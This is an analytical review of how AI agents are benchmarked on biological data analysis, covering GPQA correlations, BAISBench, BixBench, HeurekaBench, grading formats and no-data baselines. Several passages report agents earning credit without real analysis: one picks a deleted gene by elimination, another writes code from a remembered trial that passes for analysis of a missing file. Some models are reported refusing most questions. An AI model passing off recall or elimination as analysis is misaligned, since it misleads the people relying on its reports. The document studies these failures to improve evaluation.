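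GPQA looks much worse as a predictor. Six models have scores on both GPQA Diamond and GeneBench-Pro, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.09. (Using the GeneBench-Pro score on OpenAI's launch page for Luna, which is at a lower effort setting, raises the correlation to 0.14.) Gemini 3.1 Pro is second of the six on GPQA and last on GeneBench-Pro. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 1.4 points lower than Gemini on GPQA but solves GeneBench-Pro problems more than seven times as often.

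### Why the correlation shrinks near the ceiling

The low correlation doesn't establish the stronger version of premise 4, because the six GPQA scores are too close together. The highest and lowest are 2.6 points apart, which is about five questions out of 198. The choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Some of this error cancels in comparisons between the models because they answered the same questions, but luck on a few questions could still change their ranking.

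Luck on one test can't predict success on another, so it pulls the correlation towards zero. The usual correction for this depends on how much of the variation in knowledge scores reflects real differences. If half of the variation were luck, the correlation would be only about √0.5, or 0.71, even if knowledge predicted data analysis perfectly. If nine-tenths were luck, it would be about √0.1, or 0.32. Errors in the data-analysis scores would lower it further.

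Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%. When models miss only ten or fifteen questions each, a few wrong entries in the answer key may noticeably change their ranking.

A low correlation among models near the ceiling could therefore mean that GPQA has become too easy to measure differences in knowledge that still matter for data analysis, or that knowledge no longer distinguishes good analysts from bad ones. In either case, GPQA is little help in choosing between these models, so the critics' practical advice is sound here even if their explanation is wrong.

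Humanity's Last Exam would be a fairer test, because even the best scores are far below 100%. Claude Opus 5 had the second-best score on it in August 2026, 54.9%, according to Artificial Analysis. But Opus 5 ranks thirteenth of 20 models on BixBench3, with a score of 0.406, below the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* also places Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index, 51 to 47, but Sol scores well above it on BixBench3.

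Refusals might explain this reversal, but the ceiling can't. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 out of its GeneBench-Pro comparison because the model refuses most of the questions. The BixBench3 entry for Fable 5.1 is labeled "with fallback", which probably refers to a second model like the one Vals AI used on GPQA Diamond. The entry for Opus 5 has no such label, so refusals may have lowered its score.

GPQA may also miss differences in coding ability. Across the same six models, the Coding Agent Index has a rank correlation of 0.83 with GeneBench-Pro, compared with 0.09 for GPQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro is near the top on GPQA but far behind the others on coding and last on both tests with data. On LifeSciBench, where nearly half the tasks need no files, its pass rate of 23.6% is close to GPT-5.5's 25.7%.

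This supports the critics' view that written science questions leave out something important. But part of what they leave out may be the ability to write working code and stay on track through a long task, which developers can test without experimental data. An agent that can't get its script to run will fail GeneBench-Pro however good its scientific judgement is. The table doesn't separate these practical skills from scientific judgement. With only six models, even a rank correlation of 0.83 could be due to chance, since it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

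### Evidence for one general ability

The best evidence against the critics comes from studies of many more models. These studies arrange scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and estimate how many hidden numbers per model are needed to reproduce the pattern. If one number is nearly enough, a model that does well on one benchmark will usually do well on the others, and a knowledge test can stand in for many of them.

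Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula gives each model one capability number, and it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They assumed for simplicity that capability is a single number and don't believe this is literally true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, which they cite, found a second component that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

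They compared benchmark scores with each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. GPQA Diamond scores alone accounted for 75% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This multiple-choice science test was therefore a good guide to how well models handled long practical tasks, at least across models of very different strength.

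Other studies have found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, but that figure may be unreliable because some of the paper's correlations use as few as five models.

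The number of factors also depends on the method and the choice of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, explained only 33% of the shared variation. Another study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

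*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful study of recent models. It analysed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the better of two configurations on one benchmark is also better on another about 80% of the time.

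Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on professional and agent tasks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce, although it reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

This makes the stronger version of premise 4 harder to believe. If scores on most benchmarks correlate at around 0.8, we would need a reason to expect data analysis to be an exception. Critics could reply in two ways.

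Nobody has checked whether scores on knowledge questions predict scores on data analysis. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work, but none was built around raw experimental data. A general factor in their scores is therefore only indirect evidence about how models would score on a benchmark that uses such data.

The other reply is that time produces much of the correlation. Among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children read better because both height and reading ability increase with age, but within a single class height barely predicts reading. Developers likewise improve their models at many things at once, so a list that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even between separate abilities. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing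 the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no drop.

A laboratory choosing an AI agent compares models available at the same time. For that choice, the correlation across several years of models overstates how well knowledge scores predict data analysis scores, because it includes obvious differences, such as that between a 2023 model and a better one from 2026, which a knowledge test reliably detects.

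### A study that could settle the question

On this evidence, the weaker version of premise 4 holds. Nobody has shown that scores on written science questions predict skill at data analysis among models of the same generation. Establishing the stronger version, that the correlation is too weak, would require a study designed to test it.

Such a study would test models on the same scientific problem in several forms. In one version, the model might read a description of the Alzheimer's data, including that the cells come from 48 people, and choose a suitable statistical test. In another, it would receive a summary table with one row per person. In a third, it would receive the counts for every cell and identify which genes differ. All three depend on recognizing that cells from one person are not independent, so a difference in scores couldn't come from a difference in subject matter. LifeSciBench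 doesn't match its questions in this way.

The models would also take a coding test without experimental data. If knowledge and coding scores together predicted the raw-data scores, there would be little reason to think that analyzing raw data requires another ability. The critics would have good evidence that it does if models with equal knowledge and coding scores still differed consistently on raw data.

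Estimating the correlation precisely requires many models. With six models, a measured rank correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to 0.8. With 40 models and a measured value of 0.8, the range narrows to about 0.65 to 0.9. The 40 models should come from different developers and have been released within a few months of each other, so that general progress doesn't create the correlation. Testers should give each model the same time and tools, repeat every task and count refusals separately. The written questions need to be hard enough that no model scores near 100%.

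Methods for analysing the results already exist. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme models to fit to answers on individual questions. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and in the other, a single ability underlies them all. Zhu proposes checking a new benchmark by first removing the effect of release date, then testing whether the benchmark forms its own factor and measuring how well the others predict its scores.

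Even a clear answer would show only how the tests relate to each other. A raw-data benchmark could differ from GPQA because it measures scientific analysis, or because it measures something irrelevant, such as skill with a particular file format. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing benchmark scores with results from live research. The case against relying on written questions would be much stronger if agents that did better on raw data also helped laboratories reach more findings that held up in later experiments, and GPQA scores didn't predict this.

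## Computed results and scientific conclusions as the thing graded

Benchmarks that supply raw data can grade either a computed result, such as a count or a list of genes, or the conclusion about the world that a scientist draws from it. Computed results are easier to check, but scientists run analyses to reach conclusions.

*Benchmarking AI scientists in omics data-driven biological research* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAISBench, which includes questions about both computed results and scientific conclusions for a dataset of 5,499 lung cells from two newborn babies. One question is which major cell type is the most abundant. The answer is a computed result, because the analyst only has to count the cells once they are all labelled. Another question is which stage of mouse lung development the newborn human lung most resembles, with options from 1–3 days after birth to 16–20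 days. This calls for a conclusion, because the dataset contains no mouse cells. The analyst has to use outside knowledge of mouse lungs and assume that similar gene activity means a similar stage in both species.

Even a cell count becomes a scientific conclusion when it is used to describe the organ and not just the data file. The BAISBench question is about the newborn lung, but an agent can count only the cells in the file. If most of them are of one type, the agent can conclude the same about the lung only if breaking up the tissue with enzymes and freezing the cells left every type about equally well represented. Such treatments often favour some types over others.

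### Cell type annotation in BAISBench

The current version of BAISBench, which Luo and colleagues published in July 2026, has two tasks. In the annotation task, the agent receives one of 15 datasets, each from a different organ or tissue, and names the type of every cell. Each dataset contains 2,312 to 58,706 cells and 4 to 42 cell types. Experts labelled the cells with names from a tree, in which broad types branch into narrower ones. In bone marrow, for example, "dendritic cell" comes below "myeloid cell" and above subtypes such as "plasmacytoid dendritic cell".

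A cell earns 1 point if the agent's label matches the experts' label or is narrower, 0.5 if it is one level too broad (the parent) and 0.2 if it is two levels too broad (the grandparent). Any other label earns nothing. The score is the average over all cells:

score = (exact + 0.5 × parent + 0.2 × grandparent) / cells

Suppose an agent labels 1,000 cells, and 600 of the labels are exact, 200 are at the parent level, 100 are at the grandparent level and 100 are wrong. Its score is (600 + 100 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.72.

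The rule sensibly discourages weak guesses. An agent that knows the broad type but not the subtype can take a safe 0.5, so guessing the subtype raises its expected score only if it is more than 50% sure. But narrower labels earn full credit even when the answer key is too broad to check them. If the experts wrote "dendritic cell", an agent that answers "plasmacytoid dendritic cell" gets the full point whether or not it has the right subtype. Rare types also barely affect the score, because it is averaged over cells. An agent that misses a type making up 1% of the cells loses at most 0.01, even if that type was the reason for the study.

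Luo and colleagues tested five agents. AutoBA builds analysis pipelines automatically, scChat lets a researcher explore a dataset by conversation, and Biomni is a general biomedical agent. Pantheon and STELLA divide the work among cooperating agents. The researchers first checked whether each system carried out six standard steps, from quality control to finding marker genes. All five did, but their annotation scores ranged from zero to nearly the human level. AutoBA scored zero because it computed marker genes for its clusters but failed to use them to name the cells.

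STELLA did best of the five, slightly below a bioinformatician who used CellTypist, a program that labels cells automatically. AutoBA, scChat and Biomni did worse than plain code written by GPT-4o, after the researchers corrected the quality limits in that code. The human comparison is odd because the task is meant to test agents without tools like CellTypist. It mostly compares the agents' knowledge of marker genes with a trained classifier, and gives little evidence of how well a person would do by judgement alone.

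### How BAISBench tests discovery

The other task has 193 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o drafted from 41 published single-cell studies. The prompt, which Luo and colleagues printed in a later preprint, described the job as preparing an assignment for a bioinformatics class. GPT-4o had to summarise each paper's background, list the conclusions that came directly from the single-cell data, and list those that combined the data with outside knowledge. It then turned five of these conclusions into questions. It could take the wrong options from the paper or from its own knowledge, provided they were not too easy to spot.

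Five questions from each paper would make 205, but the May 2025 version had 198, and the current one has 193 after a human expert reviewed and revised the drafts. The expert was supposed to make sure that each question matched the paper and that an analyst could answer it from the data.

Some questions can't be answered from the data alone. One is about the role of certain fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, in the developing intestine. According to one answer option, they took part in the differentiation of the gut lining by producing signals called BMP ligands. An agent can check whether the cells activate the genes for those signals, but a snapshot of gene activity can't establish a causal effect on the gut lining, so the agent has to get that part from existing knowledge. Biologists normally combine data with existing knowledge in this way, so the question is a fair example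 of a conclusion.

Each question is worth one point. About a fifth of the questions have several right options. On these, the agent gets the full point for selecting all the right options and no wrong ones, half a point for selecting only some of the right options and no wrong ones, and zero for selecting any wrong option. The final score is the total points as a percentage of the number of questions.

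This implies a guessing baseline of about 25 to 28 points out of 100. A guesser who picks one of the four options at random gets a single-answer question right a quarter of the time. On a multiple-answer question with two right options, the guesser has a 50% chance of earning half a point, so the average is again 0.25. With three right options, the average is 0.375. The baseline is therefore 25 if every multiple-answer question has two right options, and 27.5 if every one has three.

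Three of the five agents, Biomni, Pantheon and STELLA, each ran this task ten times. Luo and colleagues excluded scChat because its built-in functions can't run the custom analyses needed to answer the questions, and AutoBA because it consistently failed to produce valid answers. STELLA scored highest, at about the level of the human participants, followed by Pantheon and then Biomni.

Five graduate-level bioinformaticians produced the human score, each answering about 39 randomly assigned questions. At an accuracy of around 75%, the choice of questions alone gives a score on 39 questions a margin of error of about 14 points, and the combined score on all 193 a margin of about 6 points. "Comparable to human experts" is a fair summary for the whole test, but there could still be a modest gap in either direction.

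The breakdown by topic is much less reliable. Luo and colleagues report that people did better at identifying key genes and analysing differences between cells, while the agents often matched or beat them on developmental questions. The ten categories average 19 questions each, and the margin of error for a category that size is about 20 points. A few questions, or one unusually skilled participant, could account for many of these differences.

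Biomni's score depended heavily on which language model it used. Claude Opus 4.5 brought it close to the human score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less well, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 did worse still. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the design of the agent around it. STELLA's lead only partly supports this, because it combined three models but also processed substantially more text than the other two agents. A stronger model may know more biology as well as analyse data better, and a multiple-choice score doesn't separate the two.

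### What changed after May 2025

In the first version, Luo and colleagues reported that systems did about as well as random choice on the discovery questions. A year later, the best system matched graduate-level bioinformaticians. Some of that improvement surely came from better systems, but the researchers had also changed nearly everything else.

They replaced most of the agents, revised the questions and tightened the scoring. Under the rule published in 2025, an agent earned the full point on a multiple-answer question if it selected at least one right option, with no penalty for wrong ones, so selecting every option guaranteed the point. The new rule is stricter, so it can't explain why scores rose.

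The annotation task changed even more. The earlier version had 31 datasets, and most of the systems simply ran CellTypist. A person using the same program scored 0.437, compared with 0.378 for AutoBA and 0.298 for GPT-4o, probably in part because the person chose a model to suit each tissue. The AI systems typically used CellTypist's basic model, which was trained on immune cells. The earlier version therefore partly measured whether an agent could choose the right CellTypist model. The current task depends more on an agent's own interpretation of marker genes, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

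### How reliable BAISBench's answers are

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) objects that a single language model wrote BAISBench's questions without human oversight, so the data may not support any answer to some of them. This criticism concerns the 2025 version. The expert review was a reasonable response, but it doesn't seem to have removed the problem.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, searched BAISBench's 193 questions for those that could be answered by computing a statistic from the supplied data, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a named gene. They found 22. For four of these, the data did not support the benchmark's answer.

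Four out of 22 is 18%, but with so few questions, the true rate among questions of this kind could plausibly be between about 7% and 39%. Besides lowering scores, a wrong answer key gives the point to an agent that remembers the paper's claim rather than one that analyses the data correctly.

The other 171 questions may still be sound. Many call for interpretation, and a single statistic is unlikely to settle what role a cell plays in development. This makes their answers harder to check. The answers rest on the published paper, and the Alzheimer's study showed that a published paper can be wrong about its own data.

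On the 18 questions that remained after this check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, so newer models have almost no room to improve. These scores alone don't show whether the models needed the data to answer correctly.

### What BixBench grades

BixBench came out two months before BAISBench's first version. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse and a company called ScienceMachine built it from 53 real analyses collected from bioinformatics experts. Each analysis came with a hypothesis, the input data, the code and a true-or-false verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each analysis and proposed questions, which human analysts approved, edited or rejected. After removing duplicates, the team had 296 questions, between three and eight per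 analysis. The agent is meant to answer in its own words, without multiple-choice options.

Luo and colleagues write that BioMysteryBench "mainly assesses computational outputs", but Anthropic, when introducing the benchmark, described it as grading whether a model's conclusions agree with those of scientists.

Panigrahi and colleagues quote this question from BixBench: "How many miRNAs remain significant at p ≤ 0.05 after Benjamini-Hochberg correction?" MiRNAs are short RNA molecules that regulate genes, and the correction limits false alarms when an analyst tests many of them at once. The answer is a whole number, and an agent can get it right without knowing what an miRNA does or what disease the samples came from. The question also specifies the threshold and the correction, two of the decisions an analyst would otherwise have to make.

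One question picked by the makers of a competing benchmark isn't a fair sample, but the way FutureHouse made the questions supports the same conclusion, since a model that writes questions from a record of code will tend to ask for what the code printed. Edison Scientific, which built the later BixBench3, also groups the original BixBench with tests that ask for a single answer or analysis. Anthropic's description fits the true-or-false verdict that comes with each analysis better than it fits the question about miRNAs. On this evidence, Luo and colleagues are closer to the truth, though some of the 296 questions may well ask for an interpretation.

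A question about a computed result may need to name the method, because different methods can give very different results. In the Alzheimer's data, one test flagged 14,274 genes and another flagged 26, so "How many genes differ?" has no single answer unless the question names the test. But naming the test removes the most important decision in the analysis. A conclusion can be less sensitive to such choices. Two analysts who find 26 and 16 genes could still agree on which cell type the disease affects most. If they disagree, the benchmark needs a way to decide what counts as right.

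### From 17% to 90% on BixBench

The first scores were low. Rodriques and colleagues reported 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9% for GPT-4o on the open-answer version. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts at the multiple-choice version didn't help. Telling the agent not to make plots helped a little, apparently because the models had trouble reading their own figures.

When OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it reported a score of 0.75 on BixBench. By then, other companies had started using a cleaned-up subset. Phylo, which makes the agent Biomni Lab, sampled questions from the full set and checked them for faults. According to the dataset's description, *BixBench-Verified-50*, Phylo removed some questions, reworded others and corrected some of the expected answers. This left 50 questions from 33 analyses.

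K-Dense, which sells a competing agent, reports that its system answered 45 of the 50 questions correctly (90.0%). It also lists Phylo's figures for other systems, which are 88.7% for Biomni Lab, 78.0% for Edison's agent and 65.3% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Agents are close to the benchmark's ceiling, as the title of another preprint, *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, suggests. With 50 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between the top two is too small to rank them. It is also awkward that Phylo chose and corrected the questions and has an agent near the top, although K-Dense's agent scored slightly higher.

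Cleaning up the questions probably accounts for a minor part of the rise from 17% to 90%. GPT-Rosalind got three-quarters of the original questions right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed five-sixths of them. Unless GPT-Rosalind had seen the answers in training, faulty questions can't have been the main reason for the earlier failures, and the agents themselves must have improved a great deal.

In 2025, Rodriques and colleagues wrote that saturating BixBench would be a major breakthrough for AI in research. Near-perfect scores on the 50 questions show that an agent can reliably write code, run it on unfamiliar biological files and return the requested result, which agents could not do in early 2025. But models from 2026 still fail most of GeneBench-Pro's problems, where the agent has to choose the method itself. Rodriques and colleagues may have overestimated how much would follow from getting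 the requested numbers right.

### Open-ended conclusions in HeurekaBench

HeurekaBench, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, tries to grade conclusions without offering answer choices. A question might be how the activity of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, changes in ageing muscle. The agent gets the dataset and writes its answer as free text.

Panigrahi and colleagues began with 22 papers from *Nature* and *Cell* journals whose authors had shared both data and code. Language models proposed ten findings per paper and put together code to reproduce each one. Human reviewers ran the code and kept a finding only if the output matched the paper, which left 41 of about 220 candidates, from 13 papers. The team turned these into 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions, after removing those a language model could answer from memory and checking the rest by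 hand.

This gives the answers better support than BAISBench's, because someone has confirmed that the data lead to the stated result. It also narrows the selection of findings. Several failed the check because they depended on specialised tools, and the model that wrote the code had made up how to use the tools or what they produced. The remaining findings are therefore likely to be those that fairly ordinary code can reproduce. Rerunning the original analysis also shows only that the result is reproducible, so it wouldn't have exposed the faulty choice of test in the Alzheimer's study.

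GPT-4o grades the free-text answers. It splits both the agent's answer and the reference answer into separate facts, checks which facts match, and gives a score from 1 to 5. To get a 5, an answer must contain every fact in the reference and contradict none. Additional findings don't lower the score as long as they don't conflict with the reference.

Eleven researchers with experience of single-cell data marked 25 of the same answers. The median of their scores was within one point of GPT-4o's for 24 of the 25, and the rank correlation was 0.90. All 25 answers came from one agent running one model. Most of that agent's scores across the benchmark were near the bottom of the scale, where two markers can't differ by much, so the rank correlation is better evidence than the agreement within one point that GPT-4o can tell good answers from bad ones. Because the check covered only one model, it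 doesn't show whether GPT-4o treats the writing styles of different models equally. Two other language models, used as alternative judges, did put the three best models in the same order.

Biomni running on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, got the best score, which was only 2.58. Panigrahi and colleagues then tested whether an open-weight model could catch up with the help of a critic, a language model that reviews the agent's work and suggests changes. They placed the critic either after the agent's first plan or at the end of the analysis.

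The paper's abstract gives the benefit as "up to 22%". That figure comes from one run with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in which a critic at the end raised the average score from 2.04 to 2.49. Over three runs, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.40, a 15% improvement. Percentages are also a strange way to describe gains on a scale that starts at 1. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the three-run improvement would be 30%.

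With Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the other model tested, the critic at the end slightly lowered the three-run average, from 1.85 to 1.73. Reviewing the plan at the start lowered the scores of both models. A critic at the end probably helps GPT-OSS-120B on these 50 questions, since the improvement is several times larger than the variation between runs, but there is no sign yet that it helps agents in general.

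Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the critic mainly improved poor answers and, with Qwen, damaged good ones. Some of this would happen without a critic, because they sorted the questions by score in one run. Answers that scored low partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, and those that scored high partly through good luck tend to do worse. Sorting the questions by their scores in a separate run would have been more informative.

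It's also unclear whether the critic improved the agent's analysis or only its write-up, because GPT-4o grades only the final text. The critic can send the agent back to do a missing analysis, but it can also get the agent to write a fuller answer. An agent that had done the right analysis but left a fact out of its summary would gain points by adding it, without having analysed the data any better.

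### What multiple choice loses

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, with no doubt about whether an answer matches the key. Their best-known weakness is that a solver can find the answer by ruling out the wrong options. In one BAISBench question about the newborn lung, the solver has to pick the gene that marks a group of immature fibroblasts from *SFTPB*, *HES1*, *CDH5* and *PTPRC*. Anyone who knows that *SFTPB* is typical of cells lining the air sacs, *CDH5* of blood vessels and *PTPRC* of immune cells can choose *HES1* without knowing anything about it.

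Zhang and Li observed an agent doing this. They deleted the gene *PECAM1* from a dataset and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that *PECAM1* was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left", and received full marks under BAISBench's scoring. For roughly one in five correct answers in their wider experiment with Claude models, the agent also kept its answer when the supporting evidence was removed, but changed it when the data pointed to another option. FutureHouse had acknowledged the problem of elimination in LAB-Bench and recommended having people mark open answers to check multiple-choice results.

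In *bio-benchmark*, the developer bio-xyz measured the effect for its own agent, which scored 71.3% with open answers and 90.0% with multiple choice on the 50 verified BixBench questions. If each question had four options, blind guessing on the questions it couldn't answer would add only about 7 points. The other 11 or 12 points may have come from the agent eliminating options, picking the number closest to its own result, or trying another method until the output matched one of the choices. The open-answer marking may also have rejected some acceptable answers.

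The confidence intervals bio-xyz gives for these scores are too narrow if they are meant to cover new questions. They treat 550 answers as independent, although the answers come from 11 attempts at each of only 50 questions. The original Alzheimer's analysis made the same mistake by treating cells from the same patient as independent. Both formats used the same questions, though, so the gap of almost 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

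One remedy is to add an option for "insufficient data". On the questions where Zhang and Li had removed the evidence, this option more than halved the credit that agents got for the original answer, and it didn't reduce their accuracy when the evidence was present. But when Rodriques and colleagues offered such an option on BixBench to two models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both refused so often that they scored below random guessing. The option is useful only with agents that can tell when they have enough evidence, and a benchmark of data analysis should test that ability too.

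Multiple-choice options let an agent eliminate wrong answers, and they also give it hypotheses to test. A biologist with a new lung dataset doesn't start with four possible markers, one of them right. An agent given those four doesn't have to think of a hypothesis, even if it tests each one properly and never guesses. Better wrong options can make elimination harder, but the agent still starts with the right answer in front of it.

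### What open answers lose

Open answers bring that work back, and they have few disadvantages for computed results. A program can compare a number with the answer key, and an agent will rarely get the right number by chance. But the question has to be precise about method and rounding.

Conclusions are harder to grade than computed results. The judge has to recognise the same claim in different words, and a reference answer taken from one paper contains only the findings reported there. In HeurekaBench, an agent gets no credit for finding something true and new in the dataset. An agent that lists twenty plausible findings is more likely to include those in the reference than one that commits to three, but a scientist reading the list would still have to work out which findings to believe.

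HeurekaBench has questions in both formats based on the same pool of findings, so it offers a rare chance to see whether the format changes the ranking. Panigrahi and colleagues ran Biomni with seven different models:

| Model | Open answers (1–5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.58 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% |
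| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.53 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% |

The rank correlation between the open-answer and multiple-choice columns is about 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet is well ahead on open answers, but on multiple choice it is level with models that were far behind it. Qwen3-32B comes last on open answers but gets 40% of the multiple-choice questions right.

With 50 questions, the multiple-choice scores have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the five models between 40% and 46% are effectively tied. Claude 4 Sonnet selected 85% of the correct options, more than any other model, but it also selected many wrong ones, which lowered its score on questions with several correct answers. A different rule for partial credit might have put it clearly ahead.

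The table therefore doesn't prove that the formats measure different abilities, but it does suggest that the multiple-choice questions would be a poor way to choose between these models. That is a problem for Panigrahi and colleagues' proposal to use them as a quick substitute while developers are building an agent. Multiple choice with an "insufficient data" option is a reasonable format for testing whether an agent can test a hypothesis it is given. To learn whether an agent can find something worth reporting in a new dataset, a laboratory would have to accept open answers and the extra work of checking the judge.

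### Grading the steps of an analysis

Neither format shows how the agent got its answer. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes an agent that returns a tidy plot, a ranked list of genes and a confident interpretation, but used the wrong normalisation. If the top gene happens to be the same as with the correct normalisation, a benchmark that checks only the final answer will give full marks. Phylo's own BiomniBench scores the record of the analysis as well as the answer. Phylo also makes Biomni Lab, the agent that leads on this benchmark, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

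An earlier benchmark, *BLADE* (2024), grades an agent's analysis decisions, such as which variables to use, how to transform them and which statistical model to fit. It has 12 datasets, each with a research question from the scientific literature. Several experts analysed the data independently, and the benchmark compares the agent's decisions with theirs. Language models often ran only basic analyses. Agents that could work with the data directly considered a wider range of approaches, though the range was still too narrow.

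This could catch a mistake like treating every cell as an independent observation, which a question about the final list of genes might miss. But BLADE covers fields such as education and behavioural science, so its scores are little evidence of how well an agent would do in single-cell biology. Panigrahi and colleagues also object that the agent's final interpretation isn't graded. An agent could make every decision as an expert would and then misread the result. It could also reach a sound conclusion by a route that none of the experts considered, and so lose credit for a good analysis. Adding more experts to the answer key would reduce that second risk only to the extent that their approaches differ.

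## Whether a question that comes with data needs the data

A benchmark can supply a dataset and still ask a question that a model can answer without using it. The BAISBench question about fibroblasts in the developing intestine is an example. The gene *FOXL1* is active in these fibroblasts, and mouse studies had already described *FOXL1*-positive cells just beneath the gut lining as a source of BMP ligands. Even without analyzing the data, a model trained on text about these cells has good reason to choose the option that mentions BMP ligands.

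A model can also use hints in the wording of a question, or its training data may have included the paper that the question came from. The latter is a form of contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions, answers or source papers were in the model's training data. These problems affect even the tests that critics of data-free questions built as replacements. If a model can answer a data-grounded task from memory, the task is in effect a data-free question, even though it comes with data.

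### The no-data baseline

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the files. The score a model gets this way is the no-data baseline.

If an agent answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly with the data and 60 without, the data add 20 correct answers. Blind guessing would produce about 25 of the other 60, and knowledge and hints account for the remaining 35. The gain of 20 is a quarter of the agent's score with the data, and half of the 40 questions it missed without them. If *A* is the score with data and *B* is the score without, both as fractions, the gain is *A* − *B*, and its share of the largest possible gain is (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*). A high *B* leaves little room for improvement, however well the agent analyzes the data.

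The subtraction also can't show whether a particular answer came from the data or from memory. The agent may have analysed the data properly on all 80 questions, including the 60 it could have answered from memory.

Panigrahi and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 53.37% of BAISBench's questions correctly without any data, about twice the rate expected from guessing. On the questions they wrote for HeurekaBench, it answered 34.69% correctly. On the 18 BAISBench questions that Zhang and Li audited, three Claude models averaged 83% without the data and 95% with it, so the data added 12 points, or about 70% of the 17 points left to gain.

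Those 18 questions aren't typical of BAISBench, because Zhang and Li needed questions they could answer with a single statistic. In six of them the answer is the marker gene of a cell type, which is often textbook knowledge, and on these the models scored 96% without data. GPT-5's 53% is more representative of the whole benchmark, though newer models can probably recall more.

### Data-science benchmarks without their files

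Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSGym*, ran the same check on three benchmarks for data-science agents. Without the data files, average accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. These drops are relative to the scores with the files, so a model that scored 60% on QRData with them would score about 36% without them.

Some of what remains is lucky guessing. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, while DAEval often asks for exact numbers, such as a *p*-value to four decimal places. This difference in format could explain much of the gap between the two.

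Two questions from QRData show how a model can answer without the data. One asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical. A model can guess from the name that the variable records whether someone smokes, which would make it categorical. The other asks which group of migraine patients was more often free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. A model without the file recalled the trial from a statistics textbook and wrote code to calculate the percentages from the remembered figures (10 of 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 controls). Someone who skimmed the code could easily mistake it for an analysis of the data file.

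### Names and remembered outcomes

A no-data baseline shows how well a model does without evidence, but not what it relies on instead. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, tried to find out by varying the evidence separately from the names of the things it describes. For each of 286 gene-disease pairs, they gave Claude Opus 5 a dossier of genetic evidence linking the gene to the disease and asked it to predict whether a drug programme aimed at the gene would advance beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials.

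With the names and the dossier, the model was right 78.3% of the time. When Brilli and Georgila replaced the names with meaningless codes but left every number in place, accuracy fell to 53.1%, close to the 52.1% that always giving the more common answer would have scored. When they restored the names and removed the dossier, accuracy rose to 83.6%.

They then asked the model to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it, and allowed it to answer "unknown". It gave a definite answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them (the match with the previous figure is a coincidence). When it predicted the outcome for the same pairs, again without a dossier, it was right on 84.9%. The recalled and predicted answers agreed for 93.7% of the pairs.

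The model could also estimate how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true numbers, and the relationship held among pairs of similar prominence. Biology doesn't determine that number, so the model had probably learned something about the commercial record. It may not have used this knowledge in every prediction, and a test planned in advance found no link between recognising a pair and predicting its outcome correctly.

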